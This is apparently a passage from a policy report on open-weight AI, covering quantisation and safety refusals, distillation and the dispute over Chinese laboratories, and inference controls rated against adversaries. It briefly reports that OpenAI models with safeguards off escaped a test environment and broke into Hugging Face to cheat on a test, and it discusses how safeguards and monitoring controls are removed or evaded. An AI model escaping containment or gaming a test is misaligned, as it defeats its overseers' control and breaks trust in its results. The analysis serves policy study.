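In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A good quality score for a quantised copy therefore can't show that its safeguards still work. However, another common 4-bit format changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model.

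Part of the reported damage comes from how researchers measure it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Using an automatic search for refusal phrases, they found an apparent fall of 4.7 points in refusals at 4 bits. After correcting against human labels, they estimated a fall of 3.6 points in refusals and a rise of only 2.6 points in harmful answers, since a model can fail to refuse without giving any real help.

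Kaya found that quantisation can make a model more or less compliant. At 4 bits, one of three small models complied with 35% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards), down from 45% for the original. A second model became more compliant in a different test, and the third showed no significant change. To find the cause, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, and the effects of these random errors averaged close to zero. Whether compliance rises or falls depends on the particular rounding errors in a file, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

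All three studies used small models, so they don't show what happens to a model the size of Kimi K3. The question hardly matters for a determined misuser, because anyone with the weights has more direct ways to remove safeguards. It matters more for ordinary users, who may download a stranger's copy that nobody has tested for safety. Kaya notes that people usually check only a copy's capability. A developer that releases its model in 4 bits can at least test the file the public will run.

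### Is a quantised copy the same model?

Whether a rule still covers a model after quantisation depends on how the rule identifies models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing legal thresholds count the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. A 4-bit copy has the same training history as the original, and rounding the weights adds almost no computation, so if the original is above the threshold, the copy is too. If a rule used file size instead, anyone could get a model under the limit by rounding its weights.

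Publishers of quantised copies generally treat the original licence as still relevant. VESSL AI's quantised copy, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, carries the Kimi K3 licence unchanged. NVIDIA (2026) has published a version in its own 4-bit format, which is no smaller than the original and scores within a point of it on six benchmarks. NVIDIA puts this copy under its own model agreement and lists Moonshot's licence as additional information. A company that wanted to avoid Moonshot's revenue conditions might dispute which terms prevail, but it would struggle to argue that the model isn't Kimi K3, since NVIDIA's page names Kimi K3 as the base model.

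File-matching systems usually compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, and quantisation rewrites almost the entire file, so a blocklist of hashes would miss every quantised copy unless someone added each copy's hash separately.

Searching for quantised models by name works only when uploaders label them honestly and consistently. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, found no single official label for quantised models there and had to search names and tags for terms such as "4bit". Researchers also disagree about how to count these copies. *The ATOM Report* (2026) excludes copies repackaged for local use from its count of derivative models, while *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts quantisation as a form of derivation and attributes about 4% of downloads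 to it.

Comparing the models' replies is no easier. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies, which lose almost no quality, gave exactly the same reply as the original to only 7% to 35% of prompts. A better test would compare the parameters. In the worked example, every restored value is within 0.025 of the original, and billions of such near-matches could hardly be a coincidence. The tester would have to undo any rescaling first and would need access to the file, so the test would mainly help download sites find copies of a model they have removed.

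## Distillation: training a new model on another model's outputs

Quantisation stores a model's existing parameters less precisely, so there is a limit to how small the copy can get. Distillation avoids that limit by making a new model. A developer collects outputs from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. The student has its own parameters and can be any size, so it can fit on a gaming card even if the teacher needs eight of the largest GPUs.

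Distillation often uses the same software as ordinary fine-tuning, but the training examples come from another model, usually a stronger one, rather than from people or existing records. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes distillation as a way to generate training data, which developers want in large amounts. AI companies routinely distil their own models to offer customers smaller and cheaper versions.

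### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credits Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the method. The paper starts from the observation that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers show which mistakes are more reasonable. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A student model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't get this information.

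A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all tokens j

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −(p_1 ln q_1 + p_2 ln q_2 + p_3 ln q_3 + …)

Suppose only three words can follow "The cat slept on the". The last two columns of the table show how strongly training pushes the student's score for each word up or down, first when training uses the teacher's probabilities and then when it uses only the word the teacher produced, "mat".

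| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the probabilities | Push from the written word "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| sofa | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The loss is 0.70 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.61 + 0.05 × 1.20 = 0.95. It reaches its minimum, 0.75, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training pushes each word's probability up or down according to the target probability minus the student's. If the targets are the full probabilities, training raises "sofa" slightly and lowers "moon". If the target is only the word that was written, training lowers both, even though "sofa" is a good continuation.

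A higher temperature gives the less likely words more weight. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. Hinton and colleagues used the same raised temperature for both models during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards. When they knew the correct answers, they added a second loss for matching them, usually with a much lower weight. They multiplied the loss for matching the teacher by T² to keep the two in balance, because raising the temperature shrinks that loss's gradients by about that factor.

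"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. A model's probabilities can therefore pass on an ability that the training examples don't visibly contain.

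### Training on written answers

The other form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher questions, saves the answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. The loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token.

A teacher model that gives "mat" a 70% chance will write it about 70 times in 100, so a new model can learn the teacher's probabilities from its text, though this takes more examples than training on the probabilities directly. Training on text doesn't require the teacher's weights or scores, and the two models can divide text into tokens differently. The method therefore works through an ordinary hosted service, which usually returns only text.

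### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek published a well-documented example in January 2025 along with its 671-billion-parameter model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics and programming. A version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and partly reused the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model.

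The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, going through these examples two or three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, on graduate-level science questions and on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The memory figures are for the weights at 4 bits per parameter.

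| Model | Memory | AIME 2024 | Science | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 4 GB | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
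| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (hosted, May 2024 version) | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and achieved 87% to 91% of the teacher's scores. The 70-billion-parameter student also appears in the earlier quantisation table, where its AIME score is lower (59.2) because that test used a larger set of problems.

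Guo and colleagues also checked whether the small models could have learned to reason without a teacher. They took the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. R1 had learned to reason mainly this way. The small model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% after distillation, and did worse on every other test too, even though this training took far more computation than distillation.

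Newer work applies distillation to agents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for several AI agents working together on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers, so the student learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate the teacher's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses for use in reinforcement learning.

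### What the student doesn't inherit

Small students lose more of some abilities than others. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it scored only 33.8% on the science questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. This is probably because science questions require many facts, and a small model has less room to store them.

The data also limit what the student learns. Almost all of DeepSeek's examples were single questions with single answers, and Guo and colleagues warn that this may limit R1's own ability in longer conversations. The students trained on the same data. Their scores are good evidence of ability in mathematics and programming puzzles, where a computer can check the answer, but weaker evidence of ability in long tasks with many steps. The researchers left out reinforcement learning after distillation, although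 they expected it to help substantially, so someone who added it could get higher scores than those in the table.

A teacher's safeguards may not carry over to the student. The host's filters and monitoring stay on the host's computers. The tendency to refuse harmful requests is in the teacher's weights, and a student picks it up only if the training examples include refusals. A developer who wants useful answers about programming does not need to collect refusals. Just Security reports research suggesting that distillation from a rival's model can erode safety training, leaving a student with much of the teacher's ability but weaker limits on its use. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further and counts distillation among the ways to remove a closed model's safeguards. But the student's developer can add new safeguards if willing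 and able to do so.

The student also needs to start from a good base model. All six of DeepSeek's students had already learned language, facts and some mathematics in pretraining that other companies had paid for. After training on identical data, their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6% depending on the base model. Size was not the only factor, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. A developer without a base model would have to pretrain one. Open releases therefore help distillation by supplying both teachers and base models for the students.

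### Two controls that distillation weakens

The argument for acting before release relies partly on hardware being out of reach and partly on training being expensive, and distillation weakens both points. At 4 bits per parameter, R1 takes up 336 gigabytes and needs a server, while the 32-billion-parameter student distilled from it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one gaming card. Any control based on machine size, such as a check on customers who rent many GPUs, therefore covers people running R1 but not those running only the student.

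Training the 32-billion-parameter student on three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens takes 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (12.9 × 10^9) = 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6N rule. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 FLOP, about 4,000 times higher. If each of DeepSeek's H800 GPUs performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the training takes roughly 1,700 GPU-hours and costs about $3,500 at DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating the examples at $10,000.

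Those figures exclude the computation used to pretrain the base model. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a rule that added the base's computation to the student's would produce a far larger total, though still below the EU's threshold. The teacher, R1, is also below that threshold, since pretraining its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Distillation is one of several ways a capable model can stay below a training threshold, but its last step needs unusually little computation.

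Distillation still requires someone to train the teacher model, so a compute threshold can cover the first developer to reach a new ability but not those who copy it. How soon they can copy it depends heavily on whether the teacher is closed or open.

### Closed and open teachers

The owner of a closed teacher model can see who is using it and how much. A training set the size of DeepSeek's, 4.3 billion output tokens, would cost about $65,000 at the $15 per million that Moonshot AI charges for Kimi K3. A company could afford that, but it is a lot of traffic. Anthropic says that distillation requests stand out because they are repetitive and concentrate on a few valuable abilities. The owner can then close accounts, slow them down or return less of the model's reasoning. It can also rely on its terms of service in court, if the user is within the court's jurisdiction. OpenAI's terms restrict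 the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid this without permission.

None of this is possible when the teacher model's weights are open. On a rented machine with eight B300 GPUs, at the speed Openzeka measured for 64 simultaneous users, Kimi K3 would generate 4.3 billion tokens in about 28 days for $37,000, and its maker would not know. The person running it can also see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, and a student model learns more per example from these probabilities than from text. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, so training other models on its outputs raised no dispute about permission.

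If one laboratory distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, anyone can use that student as a teacher without querying the original model. Each round of distillation loses some ability, but the original model's owner can no longer limit this further distillation.

### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, three American companies complained publicly about distillation within two weeks. OpenAI's letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives and a report by Google both date from 12 February, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to the same committee. Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax,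 over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, account records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is specific, but outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

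The US government made its own accusations later in the year. In July, within a week of Kimi K3's announcement, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had taken "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

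China rejected the claims both times. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Guo and colleagues had already addressed part of the charge against DeepSeek, writing that R1's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede, however, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, a laboratory can train on another company's outputs without sending it a request, and a strict ban on such training would require filtering the whole web.

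### How much distillation explains

Even if Chinese laboratories distilled American models, sources disagree about how much this explains their progress. A US official quoted by AsiaOne said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two American sceptics. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters in China's AI sector.

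About 800,000 examples were enough to change what DeepSeek's own small student models could do. The alleged traffic from Moonshot is more than four times that number, MiniMax's is about sixteen times, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth. The comparison is rough, because one task for an agent can take many exchanges and developers discard poor answers. Still, quantities like these could clearly improve the later stages of training, though they could not replace pretraining, because "billions of tokens" is tiny next to the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained its base model.

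Timing also weakens the claim about Fable 5. Because of the withdrawal in June, customers had had access to the model for only about eighteen days in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Fable 5's outputs could have contributed only to the last stages of Kimi K3's training, although outputs from earlier Claude models could have contributed sooner.

### The measures proposed

American companies disagree about the remedy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter defending open-weight models. Willison was surprised that the letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. OpenAI and Google signed it five months after making their own complaints. Anthropic's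 chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign. He opposed a ban on open models but called for action against industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not listed any of the companies for distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile tightened restrictions on its own service, such as limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation, which make it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

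Some evidence suggests that defences against distillation work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. This explanation comes from one anonymous source, but it suggests that Z.AI relied to some extent on the outputs of American models and that the models' owners could restrict access to them. Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year. The same source expects new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to delay the release until early 2027 or later, so limits on chips may cause a longer delay than limits on outputs.

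## Limits on inference after release

A limit on inference restricts who may run a model, what they may do with it or how much they may use it. According to the argument for acting before release, such limits do not bind the people whose misuse would matter most, because those people can run a published model themselves. How far that holds depends on which of four possible enforcers a limit relies on.

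| Enforcer | What it knows | What it can do | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the model | The account, the text of requests and answers, the tokens used | Check identity, set quotas, filter outputs, close accounts, withdraw the model | Anyone running a separate copy |
| Compute provider | The customer, the payment, the number of chips and hours | Refuse or end a rental | Anyone with their own machine |
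| Chip makers and exporters | The buyer and, if the chips can report it, their location and workload | Refuse a sale; slow or disable chips built to allow it | Anyone who already has chips or can get them elsewhere |
| Authorities applying the law to users | What users disclose and what investigators find | Fine, prosecute, exclude from public contracts | Anyone hidden or abroad |

### What each enforcer can see and stop

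A host has the most information, because every request and answer passes through its computers. It can tie requests to accounts and set a quota for each account. Ansari, who surveyed providers' documentation in May 2026, reports that Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest customer tier and 4,000 in a much higher one. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days by default, and Google's Vertex AI platform keeps them for 90. A company that hosts someone else's model can also add its own controls. Google, for example, checks images sent to the Anthropic models on its platform for child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters.

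Filters also stop some of the people they should help. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI models with their safeguards off escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. According to Uren, safeguards got in the way when Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted frontier models. The analysis meant sending real attack commands to the hosts, which couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, without any outside company's filter, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An attacker could run the model unfiltered in the same way.

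Compute providers know much less about what a customer is doing. They know who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but they don't normally inspect what runs on them, and they need extra measurements even to tell training from inference. Their main tool is to check identities and refuse suspicious customers. Ansari compares this with the rules against money laundering, under which banks in more than 200 jurisdictions identify their customers and report suspicious transfers. Those rules took thirty years to build, and Ansari thinks they work despite evasion only because countries coordinate. Cloud computing has no comparable system. The US government once proposed making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber use, but the rule never took effect and would have covered only training.

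Controls built into chips would reach people who deal with neither a host nor a compute provider. Nvidia documents a trusted execution environment in its H100 and B200 chips, a sealed area that can produce signed evidence of which program is running in it. Ansari's earlier study of hardware controls also covers chips that report their location, chips that someone can slow down remotely and chips with a built-in off-switch. Manufacturers would generally have to add such features before sale, so they would do little to control older chips. The features also couldn't determine what an output is for, since the same calculations produce a poem and a phishing email. Governments already make wide use of a simpler control, restricting who may buy the chips.

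Authorities can enforce the law against any identifiable user, whatever machine the model runs on, but only once somebody knows about the use. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes giving each party duties over the decisions it controls. Download sites would be responsible for the origin and integrity of files, product developers for what the model may access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. The rules for product developers are probably the most useful of these, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if the model has no safeguards. But a person who wants to cause harm can run their own agent and set its permissions themselves.

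### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) attempts to rate these controls systematically. It lists twenty and groups them by purpose. Monitoring records what a system is doing, verification shows that the records are true, and enforcement restricts what the system does.

| Purpose | With a technical basis in commercial use | Not yet offered by hosts |
|---|---|---|
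| Monitoring | Token counts; counts of cached and reasoning tokens; region that served the request; account identity and request logs | Logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model used; power use per request |
| Verification | Signatures on reasoning and tool calls; evaluation reports; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Hardware evidence of which model ran; mathematical proofs of inference; a hardware certificate for each output |
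| Enforcement | Access licences; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; rules for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; off-switches | – |

Fifteen of the twenty measures have a technical basis that at least one major provider already uses, often for billing or allocating capacity, so companies could probably comply fairly quickly if a government required them. Ansari expects two others, the logs of experts and the hardware evidence, to need two or three years of integration work. Proofs of inference and certificates for each output need perhaps five to ten years of research, and monitoring power use per request is speculative.

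A control in commercial use may still fail against someone trying to get around it. Ansari therefore rates each mechanism as adequate, partial or inadequate against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner) with three levels of resources. The two roles that matter most here are the user, who sends requests to a system that someone else runs, and the deployer, who runs the system. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rates adequate.

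| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against a state-level deployer, and three are partial. Most of the seventeen depend on a commercial platform to count the tokens, run the filter or close the account, and a state can avoid the platform by running the model on its own machines. Hardware evidence and signed tool calls are partial because they rely on cryptography that is hard to forge, though a state might steal the keys. Rate limits are partial because a deployer that wants to reach customers on a commercial scale still has to use someone else's platform.

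Resources matter less to this result than the table suggests. Ansari rates the mechanisms as commercial providers offer them and treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage, without rating them separately. The nine adequate ratings against a deployer with few resources therefore assume that the deployer stays on a commercial platform. Someone running a small published model on a laptop has few resources but is as free of the host's controls as a state is. Once weights are published, whether deployers can avoid those controls depends on whether they need someone else's computers.

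The fine-tuner is an adversary who changes the model and so can remove the safeguards in its weights. Ansari rates output filters inadequate against a fine-tuner with moderate resources, and rules for agents' actions, isolated tool environments and off-switches inadequate against one with state-level resources. These ratings are deliberately severe because they give no credit for parts of a control outside the model. A separate classifier, a rate limit or an account suspension can still work after fine-tuning, until the fine-tuner moves the model off the host's platform.

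Verification works somewhat better, because a changed model no longer matches the evidence for the original. Ansari rates evaluation reports adequate against fine-tuners at every resource level, but flags the rating for reconsideration because a capable adversary could skip the evaluation or submit a different model.

The study has other weaknesses. Its evidence on which mechanisms are in use comes from four commercial providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon), and Ansari searched their documentation for keywords without reading it in full. Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages. A second person rated the readiness of only seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on two. Their agreement score is 0.74 or 0.53, depending on how near misses are treated, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Nobody checked the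 ratings of how the mechanisms perform against adversaries, which matter most for published weights, so the difference between nine mechanisms and, say, seven means little. The zero for state-level deployers is more reliable, because it mostly follows from where the controls run.

Ansari also asks who could make most use of the mechanisms. Ten are primary levers for cloud and model platforms, compared with seven for national regulators, five for countries acting under a treaty and one for voluntary agreements between companies. Platforms can apply a rule to every request that passes through them, including requests to open-weight models, but this reduces privacy. Ansari thinks that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it is unsettled how much of it privacy law allows.

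### A laptop, a rented cluster and a state's own chips

A person running Inkling 2 Mini on a laptop needs no host or compute provider, and nothing on an ordinary laptop reports what the model writes. The download site may have a record of the download, but it would have similar records for many other people. Police can seize the laptop and prosecute its owner if they learn of a crime by other means. The remaining limit is the laptop itself, which writes about 60 tokens per second, or at most about 5 million a day, from a model well below the best open ones. Requiring every consumer device to report on its owner could in theory close this gap, but few democracies would accept that loss of privacy for a model of this strength.

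When a firm rents a cluster to run Kimi K3, the compute provider knows the firm's name and bank details and can see that the machines are busy. It can't infer much from the amount of use, because a customer support service and a criminal group running many agents could produce the same pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, on a US provider's machines, for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, or nearly one a second. If each took 1,000 tokens of output, the average would be about 930 tokens per second, roughly half the rate Openzeka measured for Kimi K3 on eight B300s.

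Providers learn more about misuse from identity checks and complaints than from the volume of use. If victims or the police trace an attack to a rented machine, the provider can switch that machine off within minutes. The attackers still have the weights and can move to another provider, so this limit works about as well as the least careful provider they can reach. Ansari notes that decentralised networks weaken it further by splitting a model across many owners' machines, so no one provider sees the whole workload.

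A state with its own chips doesn't depend on a host or provider, and it decides what its law allows. Other countries can limit only the number of chips it gets. Publishing weights changes little for some states. Dario Amodei argues in Anthropic's statement on open weights that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. That is plausible for China, which has laboratories close to the frontier. A state that couldn't train such a model gains far more from a release, and limits on inference can't remove that gain.

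### Harms that need many agents

The best case for limiting inference starts from quantity. Published weights are free, but each running agent needs computation, so an operation that needs thousands of agents at once needs many chips. The number that a cluster supports is

agents = total output tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each agent

On a machine with eight B300s, Openzeka measured 1,759 tokens per second for 64 simultaneous users of Kimi K3, or about 27 tokens per second for each user. That is several times faster than a person reads and a reasonable working speed for an agent. The table scales this up, using Spheron's November price of $53.92 an hour for each machine.

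| Agents at once | Eight-GPU machines | GPUs | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 8 | $1,300 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 128 | $21,000 |
| 10,000 | 157 | 1,256 | $203,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,563 | 12,504 | $2.0 million |

The spot price is probably too low for the larger clusters, since few providers have a thousand spare machines.

Memory sets a second limit. By the earlier estimates, one machine can hold 6 to 40 texts of a million tokens, depending on how its GPUs share the cache. It could hold roughly 60 to 400 agents with 100,000 tokens of context each, or somewhat fewer because part of each agent's cache has a fixed size. So in terms of memory, 64 agents per machine is about right for a simple set-up with long texts.

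Speed is less certain. In Lambda's test with longer requests, sixteen B200s gave each of 32 users only about 9 tokens per second. At that rate, 1,000 agents would need 512 GPUs and would work at a third of the speed. But agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, and experienced operators get much higher throughput from each chip. The number of GPUs needed for 1,000 agents could easily be several times higher or lower than 128.

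The break-in at Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how much output an attack requires. Suppose that each of the 17,000 recorded events required 500 output tokens, or 8.5 million in total. One machine with eight B300s running Kimi K3 would produce that in about 80 minutes. The models involved may have been more capable than Kimi K3, so this estimate compares only the quantity of output. The same machine would need 56 days to attack a thousand organisations in this way. To do it in one day, before defenders could learn from the first victims, the attacker would need 56 machines, or about 450 GPUs.

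Limits on inference can do little to stop one well-chosen attack, but they can slow a mass campaign. A rental of 450 GPUs is visible to the provider and expensive for the attacker to lose. A rule that required careful checks only above a few hundred GPUs would affect far fewer customers than a rule for every eight-GPU machine. But it would work only if providers compared records, because a customer could split the rental between several of them. Slowing a campaign helps when defenders need days or weeks to repair the software.

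How useful limits on inference are depends on whether the most serious harms require heavy use of a model. Amodei's main example of an attack that is easier than defending against it is biological. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years. Such help might take only a few long conversations, which no quota on chips would prevent. The case for limiting inference is much stronger for automated hacking, fraud and propaganda.

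A limit based on volume also weakens over time, because it holds for a given task only until a much smaller model can do it. By the 2N rule, Inkling 2 Mini needs about a thirty-fifth of Kimi K3's computation per token. If a model that small became good enough for the task, running 1,000 agents would in principle take about four GPUs instead of 128.

### Bans on using published models

A government can also limit inference by law, by forbidding people to use a published model. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese models. The possible tools were sanctions and the Entity List, both of which officials had already threatened to use in response to distillation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese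 laboratories in 2025, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence.

Both tools apply mainly to dealings with the listed company, and a firm that downloads a model's weights for free may have no such dealings. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A rule that covered such firms would probably have to forbid using the models.

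*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July and published by Nvidia, defended open weights in reply to such plans. It had 25 signatories at first, 77 by the time of PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and later more than 230. The letter concedes the main point about containment, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that relying on only a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's experience that month supports the argument about defenders, but it is one case, involving a company with unusual skills and hardware.

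Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies favoured more scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which rules made for safety protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later.

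In a statement published on 27 July, Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He accepts that open models may carry a higher risk, but thinks a ban on their use by American firms would not reduce it, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants action against distillation, limits on chip sales to China, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wants testing to settle the question. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from a ban on cheaper rivals, which makes its argument against a ban more credible. But the measures it supports would also hold back some of those rivals.

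His argument is strong where misuse is deliberate. Of the three cases above, a ban on use would bind the firm with a name and an office but would barely affect the laptop owner or the foreign state. But MacCarthy, who also calls a ban a terrible idea, points out that the ordinary use of AI models, open or closed, carries significant and foreseeable risks too. If a model gives bad medical advice or writes insecure code, the harm comes from lawful businesses, which are the users the law reaches best. MacCarthy concludes that developers of open models should have to reduce such risks like any other developer.

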